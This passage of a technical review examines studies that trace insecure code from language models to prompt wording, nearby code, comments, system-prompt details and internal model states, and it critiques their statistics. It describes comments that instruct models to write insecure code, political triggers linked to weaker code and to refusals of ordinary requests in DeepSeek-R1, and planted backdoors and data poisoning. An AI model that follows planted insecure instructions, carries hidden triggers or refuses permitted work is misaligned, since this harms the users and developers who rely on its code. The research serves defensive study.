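The type of phrase deleted also seemed to matter. Deleting a relative or question adverb, such as "how" or "where", gave Python rates of 70.4% to 85.2%, with risk ratios of 1.73 to 1.88. The rates were 47.3% to 57.1% for relative noun phrases, such as "which input", and 42.5% to 51.6% for subordinate clauses, including conditions that start with "if" or "unless". For verb phrases, the rates were about 50% for Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4, with risk ratios of 1.12 and 1.15. Only the results for adverbs and verb phrases were statistically significant.

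Cicalese and colleagues conclude that sentences late in a prompt and linking words carry constraints that keep the code secure. They advise developers to state explicitly which data is involved, how to handle it and under what conditions, and warn that shortening a prompt can make the code less secure. The advice is sensible, but the experiment supports it only weakly.

### Long requests can produce the same pattern

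The main problem is that the risk ratios compare one group of variants with the rest, instead of comparing each variant with its own unedited request. The last row of the table covers deletions from the sixth sentence, so it describes only long requests, those with at least six sentences. If long requests tend to ask for riskier programs, such as complete web applications, their rate of insecure code will be high whatever the experimenter deletes.

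An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 90 requests have one sentence each and lead to a flaw 30% of the time, while ten requests have six sentences each and lead to a flaw 90% of the time. Each sentence yields five variants, each with one phrase deleted, and no deletion changes the flaw rate. The 50 variants that lose a phrase from the sixth sentence have a flaw rate of 90%. The other 700 average 51%, because most of them come from short requests. The risk ratio is therefore 1.75, when it should be 1.

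The real groups are also small. The published percentages fit a group of 22 variants for the sixth sentence (19 out of 22 is 86.4%) and 27 for relative adverbs. The 22 variants probably come from very few requests, because Tony and colleagues limited the original descriptions to 100 tokens, which seldom leaves room for six sentences. In Java, the seemingly high rates for relative adverbs amount to three or four vulnerable programs per model.

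The significance tests treat all these variants as independent, although variants of one request are nearly identical. With m variants per request and a correlation of ρ between their results, n programs carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 4,320 variants, about 29 per request and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 290. The requests themselves also overlap, since Tony and colleagues derived up to three of them from each of 54 programming scenarios. *The Illusion of Safety* deals with a similar problem by grouping programs by task in its statistical model.

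The Java results have another problem. According to the paper, deletions from the first sentence were the risky ones, with risk ratios of 1.61 to 2.31. But for Athene-V2, those deletions had a vulnerability rate of 9.70%, compared with 9.62% for all Java variants. A ratio of 1.69 would require about 98% of the variants to be first-sentence deletions. The Python figures imply about 73%, even though the requests differed only in the language named. CodeQL couldn't analyse some of the Java programs, but they were too few to explain the difference.

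The paper also contradicts itself about the unedited requests. Its text says that the Python variants had a lower vulnerability rate than the originals, by up to 7 percentage points, but its table shows a higher rate for all three models:

| Model | Original requests, Python | Variants, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 40.7% | 45.5% |
| Phi-4 | 38.0% | 45.2% |
| Athene-V2 | 37.3% | 39.1% |

Even if the table is right, these differences are weak evidence that deletions do harm. With one program for each of 150 requests, the original rates have a margin of error of about 8 points. Long requests also contribute more variants, which alone could raise the variants' average.

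The explanation that late sentences contain security constraints is doubtful for this collection. Tony and colleagues removed warnings about vulnerabilities, and they derived 85 of the 150 requests from vulnerable code. Their sample request describes a web page that checks an address before redirecting visitors to it. According to the last sentence of the request, the check should accept any URL containing "example.com". This check is the flaw, because an attacker can include that text in a malicious address, so deleting the sentence might well make the program safer.

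Deletions that make code safer are the most useful for tracing a flaw, because they identify the phrases that encouraged it. Cicalese and colleagues found significant results of this kind but discussed only deletions associated with more flaws. They also counted any weakness that CodeQL found, so a program that lost an SQL injection flaw and gained another type of flaw would appear unchanged.

They repeated part of the experiment, with 109 original requests, 353 variants and three programs for each, and found the same trends. This makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't solve the problem of long requests. A proportional sample of 353 variants would include only about two sixth-sentence deletions.

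A better analysis would calculate the change for each variant c of each request x,

R(x without c) − R(x)

and average it first within requests and then across them. Cicalese and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could make a rough version of this comparison without generating any more code. With one program from each original request, it would be noisy, but it would no longer confuse the effect of a deletion with the length of the request.

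### Changing a single character

Sternfeld and colleagues compared each edited request with its unedited version. They used CWEval, a benchmark of 108 tasks across C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Each task has one test of whether the program works and another of whether it is secure.

Each token in a request was edited 18 times, and each edit produced a separate version of the request. Six edits replaced one character with a random letter, six replaced three characters, and six replaced the whole token with a similar one. Requests average 100 to 146 tokens, depending on the model and language, so a typical task had about 1,800 to 2,600 edited versions. The main experiment used CodeLlama 70B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen3-Coder 30B at temperature 0.

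In their clearest example, DeepSeek-Coder writes the function for unpacking an archive. The original request says to return True on success and "otherwise," to return False if an error occurs. Replacing the comma with a V, which gives "otherwiseV", was enough to make the model leave out the check that files stay inside the destination folder. The new function still checked that the archive and the folder existed, but an attacker's archive could now overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. (Even the original check had a gap that the security test missed. It compared paths character by character, so it would accept a neighbouring folder called `data-old` when the destination was `data`.)

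Edits of this kind did more harm than good on average, especially with CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. Qwen3-Coder was the least fragile of the three. Some edits changed the result for many Python tasks, but only a small share of the edits to each task did. Fewer Go tasks were sensitive, but a large share of the edits to those tasks changed the result.

One of the paper's main measures is the share of weaknesses for which at least ten edits changed the code's security without changing whether it worked. This is a low bar, since ten edits out of 1,800 is only 0.6%. The measure shows that fragile spots are common across tasks, but a particular typo may still be unlikely to cause a vulnerability.

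At temperature 0, a flip also doesn't show how strongly the edit influenced the model. In the running example, an edit that moves the security margin from 0.05 to −0.05 changes the output from insecure to secure, even though the f-string's probability falls only from 51.2% to 48.8%. Requests near a tie will therefore appear the most sensitive to edits.

Sternfeld and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the experiment at temperature 0.8. Testing 1,800 edits at the 5% level could produce about 90 false alarms even if no edit had any effect, so they used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%. Some edits still had significant effects in every combination of model and language. With only ten programs per request, an effect has to be large to be detected, so these are unlikely to be just near-ties.

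The pattern was broadly similar for gpt-oss-120B and Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, and the larger model, gpt-oss-120B, was the more fragile of the two. The experiment didn't include any leading commercial models.

### When the exact change matters more than the place

Edits near the middle of the request did the most damage on average. The effect grew over the first third and declined towards the end. Cicalese and colleagues instead found a steady rise towards the end in Python, but the requests had different structures. In the CWEval requests, the end often repeats earlier information in a list of inputs and return values.

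The position of an edit explained only part of the result. At most sensitive positions, the exact characters mattered more than the loss of the word. Only a few of the 18 edits at each of these positions changed whether the code was both functional and secure. If the model had depended on the word's meaning, most edits that damaged the word should have had the same effect. Replacing a whole token also had about the same effect overall as replacing one character.

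Qwen3-Coder, however, wrote a C function that builds a web address from a trusted domain and a user-supplied subdomain, and at least 70% of the edits at certain positions in the request's worked examples changed the outcome. Damaging the examples led the model to drop its check of each character in the subdomain. Without this check, an attacker may be able to make the server contact an address they choose.

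In a similar Python task, damaging the example made the code more secure. The original request included the sample user ID "aBc123", and Qwen3-Coder wrote code that didn't check the ID. When Sternfeld and colleagues changed the sample value or the words "user ID", the model usually added a check that the ID contained only letters and digits. They suggest that the model relied more on its training once part of the request no longer made sense. This explanation is untested, but many different edits at the same positions removed the flaw, which is much better evidence for attribution than a single successful typo.

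### Predicting a flip before the model writes code

Sternfeld and colleagues also examined whether the model's internal state already indicates that its code will be insecure. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from the hidden state at the prompt's last token whether the resulting program would be both functional and secure. They trained a separate probe for each model, language and weakness.

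They measured accuracy with the AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen good program than to a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(score of good > score of bad) + ½ P(scores are equal)

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, suppose three good programs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two bad ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The good program scores higher in five of the six pairs of one good and one bad program, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

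The mean AUC was 0.753 for input-handling flaws, where the program passes untrusted data to something sensitive, such as a database or a file path. The AUC for SQL injection was 0.780. The mean was 0.674 for insecure defaults, where the fix is usually one safer setting or algorithm. Each group had nine weaknesses, and the input-handling weakness had the higher AUC in 68 of the 81 possible cross-group pairs (p = 0.009).

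Sternfeld and colleagues interpret this as a difference in timing. Adding a validation step changes the structure of a function, so the model may settle on it before writing any code. Choosing between two hash functions changes only a word or two, so the model may not settle on one until it reaches that point. This would also explain why the flaw involving AES encryption, which takes several lines to fix, was an exception in the second group, with an AUC of 0.761.

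However, the probes may partly predict whether the program works. A program counted as bad if it was insecure or didn't work, and probes trained to predict only whether it worked had similar mean AUCs of 0.731 and 0.675. To isolate security, a probe would have to distinguish secure from insecure programs among those that work. Sternfeld and colleagues also assigned the weaknesses to groups by hand. If they did so after seeing the scores, the p-value is too low.

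The training and test data were edited versions of the same requests, often only a few characters apart, so these AUCs don't show how well a probe would do on a new request. Even if a probe did well on new requests, that would only show that the hidden state contains information about the outcome, not which words put it there or whether the model uses it.

### What a flip proves

If an edit changes the vulnerability rate over repeated samples, the model is sensitive to that edit. It is a stronger claim that the model relies on the meaning of the edited word. If that is true, different edits that remove the meaning will have similar effects, and edits that preserve it will have little or no effect.

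The "otherwiseV" case doesn't meet this standard. The word is still easy to read, and a later line of the request repeats that the function should return True on success and "otherwise, False". The edit removed almost no information, so it is hard to argue that DeepSeek-Coder included the path check because of what "otherwise" means. The odd token may have disturbed the model's processing in some other way.

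A second example has the same problem. Qwen3-Coder originally wrote a C++ function that listed the files in a directory and safely passed the directory's name as a separate argument. When Sternfeld and colleagues changed "path" to "LotY" in the request, the model wrote a function that pasted the name into a shell command, which let a visitor run commands on the server. They attribute this to the loss of a cue that the name was untrusted, but the edited request still describes the directory as "user-provided" twice.

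In the invented Flask request, the evidence that the model relies on the sentence's meaning is stronger, because deleting the sentence lowered the rate of the flaw, while neither rewording it nor deleting a different sentence did. The experimenter could strengthen the evidence further by replacing the sentence with one that means the opposite, or by adding it to similar requests that lack it. If the flaw becomes rarer in the first case and more common in the second, the developer has learned something about the instruction that may help with other requests. Correcting "otherwiseV" would restore the path check in one request to one model, but the developer wouldn't learn from it how to word other requests.

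## Check the surrounding code, comments and unrelated details

The request is often a small part of the prompt. A coding agent also receives existing files, the comments in them, and a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever set up the tool). Any of this material could lead to a flaw that rewording the request would not remove. Each piece can be tested the same way as a phrase in the request, by changing it alone and comparing vulnerability rates.

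### Flawed and fixed examples

In the running example, the model imitates the insecure query in `find_order`. *SoK: Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for this kind of imitation and found little. The study used 200 functions drawn at random from BigVul, a collection of C and C++ functions from real projects, with versions from before and after a security fix. The 200 functions covered 75 types of weakness. Six models received the vulnerable version in one condition and the patched version in the other, and wrote a new function in the same programming style. A language model then judged whether the new function had the original type of weakness.

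| Model | Flawed after patched example | Flawed after vulnerable example | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 46.5% | 1.0 |
| o3 | 40.5% | 45.0% | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 53.0% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.5% | 49.0% | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 45.5% | 48.0% | 2.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 47.5% | 50.5% | 3.0 |
| Average | 45.4% | 48.7% | 3.3 |

No single difference was statistically significant. Wu, Li and colleagues conclude that models don't pick up vulnerabilities from examples and that the flaws reflect the models' ingrained tendencies.

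The most informative result is that 45% of the new functions were still flawed after patched examples. If the flaw in the example had caused most of the flaws in the output, fixing it should have removed most of them. The remaining flaws must come from something the two conditions share, such as the task, the example's general style, or a tendency learned in training. The experiment can't separate these. It also didn't test the model without an example, so it can't show whether patched code helped or harmed compared with no example.

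The evidence that vulnerable examples do no harm is weaker. With 200 functions per condition, the sample-size formula for comparing two rates gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 14 points or more. All six differences also point the same way, which would happen by chance once in 32 experiments if the models' results were independent. (They aren't fully independent, since every model received the same functions.)

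An unreliable judge would also hide part of any effect. If it makes errors at the same rates in both conditions, then

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

where sensitivity is the share of flawed programs the judge catches and specificity is the share of sound programs it clears. At 65% for each, a true difference of 11 points would appear as 3.3. This is a realistic level of error. In another experiment in the same paper, the six models scored only 0.61 to 0.66 on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, when they classified C and C++ functions as vulnerable or not.

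The paper's counts of individual cases don't match its rates either. For the average model, 47.8 flaws appeared only after the vulnerable example and 31.2 only after the patched one. Those counts imply a difference of 8.3 points, but the rates differ by 3.3.

The main prompt also asked for a function that solved a different problem in a different domain, so the flaws had little chance to carry over. A missing length check in an image decoder may have no counterpart in a function that calculates interest. The paper reports consistent results for three other prompts, including one that asked for exactly the same coding patterns, but doesn't give their rates.

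### When the flaw fits the new task

Sun and colleagues found a much larger effect using 20 pairs of C and C++ tasks. The two tasks in each pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. In each task, the agent had to fill in missing code where a memory-safety flaw had once occurred. Across five agents, the share of secure implementations was 25.0 to 49.0 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure, and 35.4 points lower on average. They tested each implementation with an input known to trigger the original flaw, so the result doesn't depend on a judging model.

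One task came from OpenSC, a library for smart cards. The agent had to write code that builds a file path, and a neighbouring file contained similar code. That neighbouring code checked that the path stayed within its allotted memory in only one of the project's two versions. The log shows that GPT-5.6 Sol opened the neighbouring file before writing, and it included the check only when the neighbouring code had it. A missing-check flaw in the output can therefore sometimes be traced to a similar gap in the prompt.

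The effect was smaller when the agent didn't need the surrounding code. Sun and colleagues also had three agents write web applications in a folder that held other, unrelated applications. Compared with an empty folder, insecure applications lowered the share of working and secure programs by 3.4 points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. When the existing applications had flaws that couldn't occur in the new one, the changes were small and inconsistent. This may explain the BigVul result, since most of those functions had to solve an unrelated problem. But the two studies also used different models and tests, so the explanation isn't established.

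The influence of existing code also depends on the instructions. In the C and C++ projects, asking agents to follow the existing style widened the gap between secure and insecure surroundings to 39–55 points. Warning them not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed it. In the web applications, though, agents given this warning benefited less from secure surrounding code than agents told to follow the existing style. An experimenter who removes the style instruction and the insecure function only separately could therefore miss how much the effect of each depends on the other.

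For a developer, the most direct test is to repair the suspect function and generate the new code again. Repairing the function changes little except the flaw, while deleting it also removes useful information about the project. When an agent wrote the code, the candidates are the files it opened, which can be found in its log, and the search methods for long prompts can shorten the list. Repairing all similar functions together is worthwhile because the effect on web applications grew as Sun and colleagues raised the number of neighbours from one to five.

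### Comments that carry old code or instructions

Comments never run, but a model processes them like any other text. *Comment Traps* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied code that programmers had disabled by turning it into a comment. Of 6,403 popular Python projects on GitHub, 84.6% contained such code.

One study took 1,000 files with a known defect, cut out the defective lines, and pasted them back as a comment near the gap. GitHub Copilot and Cursor, running GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then filled the gap. Defects were more common with the defective comment than with no comment or a random piece of commented-out code, reaching up to 58.2%. Telling the tools to ignore the defective comment reduced defects by no more than 21.8%.

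The random comment is a valuable control because it separates the effect of the defective code from the effect of an extra comment. But only 207 of the 1,000 defects were security vulnerabilities. Most of the others were ordinary bugs or hard-to-maintain code, so the overall figures may not hold for security flaws.

A comment can also contain an instruction. *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) measured what happens when a comment explicitly asks for insecure code, as one might in a file from an untrusted source. The study tested ten open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on 700 small Flask tasks with such a comment and 700 ordinary Python tasks without one. The averages for ordinary tasks below come from the paper's published rates for each model.

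| Models | Vulnerable on ordinary tasks | Vulnerable with an insecure instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Four base models | 4.3% | 86.5% |
| Six instruction-tuned models | 3.3% | 84.5% |

Individual models ranged from 1.7% to 5.1% on ordinary tasks and from 77.4% to 92.3% with the comment. Leaving out the detector most closely matched to the requested flaws lowered the range with the comment to about 46% to 79%, still far above the range on ordinary tasks.

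The malicious comment and the choice of tasks both contributed to the gap of about 80 points. Every Flask task passed user input to a sensitive operation, such as a database query, while most of the ordinary tasks offered little opportunity for a vulnerability. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this. On the security benchmarks described at the start, models wrote flaws in 13% to 76% of working programs without any malicious comment, so the right baseline could be far higher than 5%. A fair comparison would use the same Flask tasks with a comment that asks for the same feature but not the flaw. It would also need a test for the specific flaw the malicious comment requested, because a general detector may flag unsafe code that was already in the file.

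In these tasks, the comment also described the code the model had to write, so it worked much like a request. The experiment shows that these models usually follow an explicit instruction in a comment. It doesn't show how much a passing remark or an outdated note would matter, and it included no frontier models.

Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, made little difference. In three pairs of closely related models, the tuned version wrote vulnerable code 2.7 to 8.1 points less often than the base version. Moving the comment to the top or bottom of the file had no significant effect, although a test on 30 tasks and two models could have missed a moderate effect. A developer tracing a flaw should therefore check comments throughout the file, not just those next to the flawed line.

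### A place name in the system prompt

Even a detail unrelated to the code may affect its security. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. The company wrote 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant details to the system prompt, such as the customer's line of business and location. It tried 121 configurations, including one with no added details, and had the model write five programs per task in each.

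With no added details, 19% of the programs were vulnerable. When the system prompt placed the work at an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the baseline, and the absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points.

Another language model scored each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person also scored. That is accurate enough to compare averages, provided political terms in the code don't bias the scoring model. Exploit tests would rule out this bias.

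The design gives 250 programs per configuration. If they are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 1 to 16 percentage points. If none of the 120 altered prompts had any effect, about six would still differ from the baseline at the 5% significance level. If CrowdStrike chose the Tibet example because it was striking, the figure probably overstates the true effect. The company says mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China) made code significantly less secure, but it doesn't publish a separate rate for each.

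The comparison also changes two details at once, because the baseline mentions neither Tibet nor an industrial control system. A better baseline would mention an industrial control system based in the United States. The company had both details on its list, so it may already have this result.

In a follow-up, DeepSeek-R1 built a website for Uyghurs several times, and every version had severe flaws. In 35% of them, it stored passwords with weak protection or none. CrowdStrike reports milder flaws in websites for a football fan club but doesn't say how often they occurred.

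CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and the company suggests that training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with negative qualities, and so to behave worse when they appear. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that the model was deliberately trained to write insecure code. It compares the result to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour elsewhere.

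The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the program in detail in its reasoning. Training probably affected how the model responds to the name, but the refusals don't show that the same training causes security flaws. Testing that would require comparing the model before and after that training.

CrowdStrike cautions that the effect is an average and that the trigger words don't produce insecure code every time. The company sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in results like this one. The research literature appears to contain no independent replication, although anyone with enough hardware can run the model. A replication would need about 410 programs from each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 19% to 27.2%. It would also need new tasks, because CrowdStrike's report lists the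 added details but not the 50 tasks.

### Known triggers as an answer key

An attribution method is hard to check when nobody knows which part of the prompt caused the flaw. Researchers can create a known cause by planting a backdoor, which means training a model to behave in a certain way whenever a chosen trigger appears. They then check whether the attribution method gives the trigger the highest score. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses backdoors to compare attribution methods on image classifiers.

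Single trigger words can be easy to find. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) reports that attribution ranked the trigger word first in 499 of 500 cases for a model that processes images and text. The attribution explained a backdoor detector's score, not the model's own output.

Other triggers are harder to trace to specific words. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), integrated gradients picked out the trigger "cf", but when the trigger was the input's length, they highlighted only a region around the length limit. So a method that finds trigger words may not be able to explain a flaw that depends on the whole prompt.

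The DeciX experiment with its two planted flaws seems to be the only clear example of this test for insecure code. Nobody appears to have compared several attribution methods this way on a current code model.

Two related studies use known triggers of insecure code for other purposes. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) traces vulnerable completions to the poisoned training examples behind them, rather than to words in the prompt. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) tests whether a model with a backdoor can report its own trigger.

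Sun and colleagues came close to such a test without planting a backdoor. They asked three agents to explain vulnerable code that the agents had written next to insecure examples. In 75.0% to 78.8% of cases, the explanation was that the agent had followed other code with a similar flaw. These explanations fit the measured effect of the insecure examples. But a plausible explanation can be wrong for a particular program, and the researchers didn't ask for explanations of code written next to secure examples.

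Their tasks would make a good test set for attribution methods, because swapping the secure and insecure versions shows how much the surrounding code matters. If R₁ is the failure rate with the suspected cause and R₀ the rate without it, then at least

(R₁ − R₀) / R₁

of the failures with the cause present would not have happened without it. For GPT-5.6 Sol in the C and C++ projects, the rates were 58% and 9%, so this share is at least 84%. For the Tibet prompt it is only 30%, even if CrowdStrike's figures are exact. An attribution method that blamed Tibet for every flaw could be wrong about most of them.

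A test should therefore compare the size of each score with the measured change in the vulnerability rate, not just check which part ranks first. It should also include cases like the BigVul tasks, where repairing the example barely changed the measured rate. A method that always attributes the vulnerability to the nearest insecure function would do well on the C and C++ projects but fail on cases like these.

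## Follow the effect inside the model

If repairing `find_order` and `find_invoice` makes the next query secure, those functions influenced the query, but the repair doesn't show how their influence reached it. Each of the model's layers updates the hidden state of every token. Llama-3.1-8B, the model in many of the experiments below, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Each layer contains 32 attention heads and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately.

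Anyone with the model's weights can record these numbers, change them and see how the output changes. For a security flaw, this could show whether the model represented the code as insecure while writing it. It could also show which internal steps connected the prompt to the flaw, but researchers have studied this much less.

### Reading security from hidden states

A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state h by a weight, adds a constant, and turns the sum into a probability:

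P(secure | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the probe separates secure code from insecure code.

Yan and Yao trained probes for five weaknesses: path traversal, cross-site scripting, code injection (CWE-94), faulty certificate checks (CWE-295) and unsafe deserialisation. Their dataset has 9,342 pairs of secure and vulnerable Python programs written by Llama-3.1-8B. In 5,082 pairs, the vulnerable program came from a prompt that asked for a vulnerability. For the probes, they used only the other 4,260 pairs, in which both programs came from the same ordinary prompt.

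The probes were right 71% to 87% of the time at the best layer for each weakness. That layer was between the 9th and the 11th for four weaknesses and was the last layer for certificate checks.

These probes read an average over all the tokens of the finished program, including the flaw. A probe for certificate checks could succeed by detecting `verify=False`, the setting that turns the check off, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model represented the flaw before writing it. Probes on the prompt's last token, like those of Sternfeld and colleagues, come closer to testing that.

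### A direction for secure code

A concept direction is a list of numbers that points from hidden states without some property towards hidden states with it. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger and colleagues computed one for security from pairs of code snippets:

1. Show the model a secure and an insecure snippet for the same task, labelled (A) and (B), and ask which it chooses.
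2. Append the letter of the secure snippet and record the hidden state there.
3. Do the same with the letter of the insecure snippet.
4. Subtract the second hidden state from the first, and average the differences over all pairs.

v = average of [h(question, secure letter) − h(question, insecure letter)]

The secure snippet is (A) about half the time, so the effect of the letter itself cancels out. The researchers had over 400 synthetic pairs for each programming language, but about 50 were enough to give nearly the same direction.

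Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the security directions from Python, C/C++ and Java had cosine similarities of 0.58 to 0.85 with one another. The similarity between the Python security direction and a direction for working code was only 0.02, so the model seems to represent security and correctness separately.

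Their main example is a pair of functions that hash passwords. One is secure, and the other uses MD5, an outdated algorithm so fast that an attacker can test huge numbers of guesses. The researchers compared the hidden state of each token at layer 15 with the security direction. The three tokens with the highest similarity were in the secure function, and tokens in the MD5 function had strongly negative similarity. From results like this, they conclude that models are often "aware" of a flaw as they write it.

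The example doesn't establish that. The hidden state at the token `md5` already has `md5` as an input, so it shows how the model recognises the algorithm once its name is in the text. Models can often recognise flaws in their own code on review, as Blain and Noiseux found. To test whether a model is aware of the flaw when it chooses the algorithm, an experimenter would have to measure the hidden state just before `md5`, in many programs. The paper gives one pair of functions as an illustration and no rate for generated programs in general.

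The direction may also partly represent the amount of code rather than security. Secure code often contains extra checks, and the two snippets in each Java pair differ in length by 159 characters on average.

### Whether the model uses the direction

Even a perfect security direction might have no effect on what the model writes. Imagine a hidden state with just two numbers, a and b. The first is 1 for secure code and −1 for insecure code, but the security margin is 2b. A probe that reads a is always right, yet changing a never changes the code. More generally, if an output depends on the hidden state through w · h, then moving the hidden state by αv changes that output by

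α (w · v)

This is zero whenever v is perpendicular to w, however well v separates the two kinds of code.

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden states while the model writes, to test whether the direction affects the output. Wendlinger and colleagues steered six models on 91 coding tasks. The table gives the share of working programs that passed two static analysers.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered towards secure | Steered towards insecure |
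|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.8% | 50.1% | 47.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5% | 61.9% | 60.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 57.3% | 60.8% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 60.0% | 65.0% | 56.5% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 57.4% | 62.8% | 53.4% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 56.3% | 61.0% | 51.0% |

In the last four models, steering along the direction or against it moved the share the expected way, by 3 to 6 points. This is decent evidence that the direction has some influence in those models. But most of the flaws remained, so it is at best one influence among several.

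The result is weakest for Llama-3.1-8B, the model used in the MD5 example. Steering it towards secure code raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure from 49.7% to 52.9%, but mainly because more programs worked. Among working programs, the share that were secure changed by 0.4 points, which is well within the margin of error. Tripling the steering strength didn't help.

Steering can also change more than its target. In one task, steering towards secure code produced a database query with placeholders, and steering the other way produced a query that joined strings together. Only the secure version inserted a fourth value, the word "buy".

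### Switching off attention heads

A knockout experiment removes a component instead of adding a direction. Yan and Yao set one attention head's output to zero at every token of the program, then used teacher forcing to measure how the length-adjusted security margin changed:

effect of head = M(head off) − M(head on)

If the margin rises, the head had been favouring the secure code. (Their own formula puts the secure program first, which reverses the signs.)

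They also trained a probe on each head's output to check whether the heads that best distinguish secure from vulnerable code also have the most influence on the choice. For every weakness, the rank correlation between a head's probe accuracy and its knockout effect was close to zero (between −0.072 and 0.023), and the most influential head was never among the 64 with the highest probe accuracy.

This supports the warning that readable information may not affect the output, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it uses signed effects. Suppose the heads with the most accurate probes had the largest effects, with half favouring secure code and half favouring vulnerable code. The positive and negative effects would cancel, and the correlation could be near zero even though those heads mattered most. A better test would correlate probe accuracy with the absolute size of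 the effect.

The knockouts also covered only 256 of the 1,024 heads, those with the highest probe accuracy. Leaving out the rest narrows the range of accuracies, which tends to shrink a correlation, and may have excluded the most influential head. The choice of 256 was close to arbitrary for path traversal, where no head's probe reached 65% accuracy, compared with 960 heads for certificate checks.

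### Steering at the influential heads

Yan and Yao then compared three ways of steering groups of heads. They chose the heads by probe accuracy in the first and by knockout effect in the second. The third, called DuoSteer, added a second direction at another set of heads, which partly overlaps the first set. They computed this second direction from pairs of secure programs in which only one worked. The next table gives vulnerability rates for Llama-3.1-8B, measured by CodeQL.

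| Weakness | Unsteered | Heads chosen by probe | Heads chosen by knockout | DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9% | 34.3% | 27.1% | 30.0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% | 52.9% | 17.6% | 3.9% |
| Code injection | 51.0% | 45.1% | 33.3% | 37.2% |
| Certificate checks | 5.9% | 9.8% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 64.7% | 23.5% | 19.6% | 0.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, DuoSteer reduces the vulnerability rate by 26.9% on average and improves correctness by 7.5%, where both figures are percentage points. But the rates in the paper's table fall by 26.1 points on average, from 41.9% to 15.8%. The abstract's figure probably comes from counting the 1.9-point rise for certificate checks as a fall, which gives 26.9. The 7.5-point gain in correctness is right, but it is an average that includes both a 35.3-point gain for unsafe deserialisation and an 11.5-point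 loss for path traversal.

Each rate comes from only 51 to 70 programs, but the large effects on cross-site scripting and deserialisation are unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers picked the steering settings that did best on the same tasks used to measure these rates. When they chose settings on separate data, DuoSteer still improved a combined score for security and correctness on four of the five weaknesses. Nothing worked reliably for path traversal. A second model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, showed a similar pattern, and its cross-site scripting rate fell from 27.5% to 2.0%.

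Steering the heads chosen by knockout lowered the vulnerability rate by 20.8 points on average, compared with 8.8 for heads chosen by probe. This fits the idea that a head's influence on the output matters more than how well a probe can read it. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because each method ran at its own best settings. For cross-site scripting, where the gap was widest, the heads chosen by probe were steered at half the strength of those chosen by knockout.

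These results show that a change at certain heads can prevent a flaw, but not that the flaw arose there. The paper contains some evidence that it often arises elsewhere. The researchers also tried prompts that listed security pitfalls to avoid, and looked at the cases where this turned a vulnerable program into a secure one. At the most influential head for each weakness, the successful prompts changed the output in a direction almost perpendicular to the steering direction (the absolute cosine similarity was below 0.02). So the prompts seem to have made the code secure in a different way from steering.

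This finding covers one head per weakness and may not hold for other heads. It is still the paper's most relevant result for prompt attribution, because it is a reason not to assume that a prompt works through a direction that is good for steering.

### From internal features back to the prompt

Researchers studying whether code works have gone a little further in connecting internal findings to the prompt. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. Each direction, called a feature, ideally stands for a single idea. Tahimic and Cheng searched the features of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, for ones that differed between correct and incorrect solutions to short Python problems.

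One feature predicted incorrect code with an F1 score of 0.821, but if 70% of the programs were wrong, flagging every program would score 0.82. The feature's AUC was about 0.6, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Each prompt had a problem description, some test cases and a line to start the solution, so Tahimic and Cheng could check which section the model attended to during steering. Steering towards correct code raised the share of attention on the test cases by 14.6 percentage points, and steering towards incorrect code lowered it by 12.7. They conclude that success depends on attending to the test cases instead of the description.

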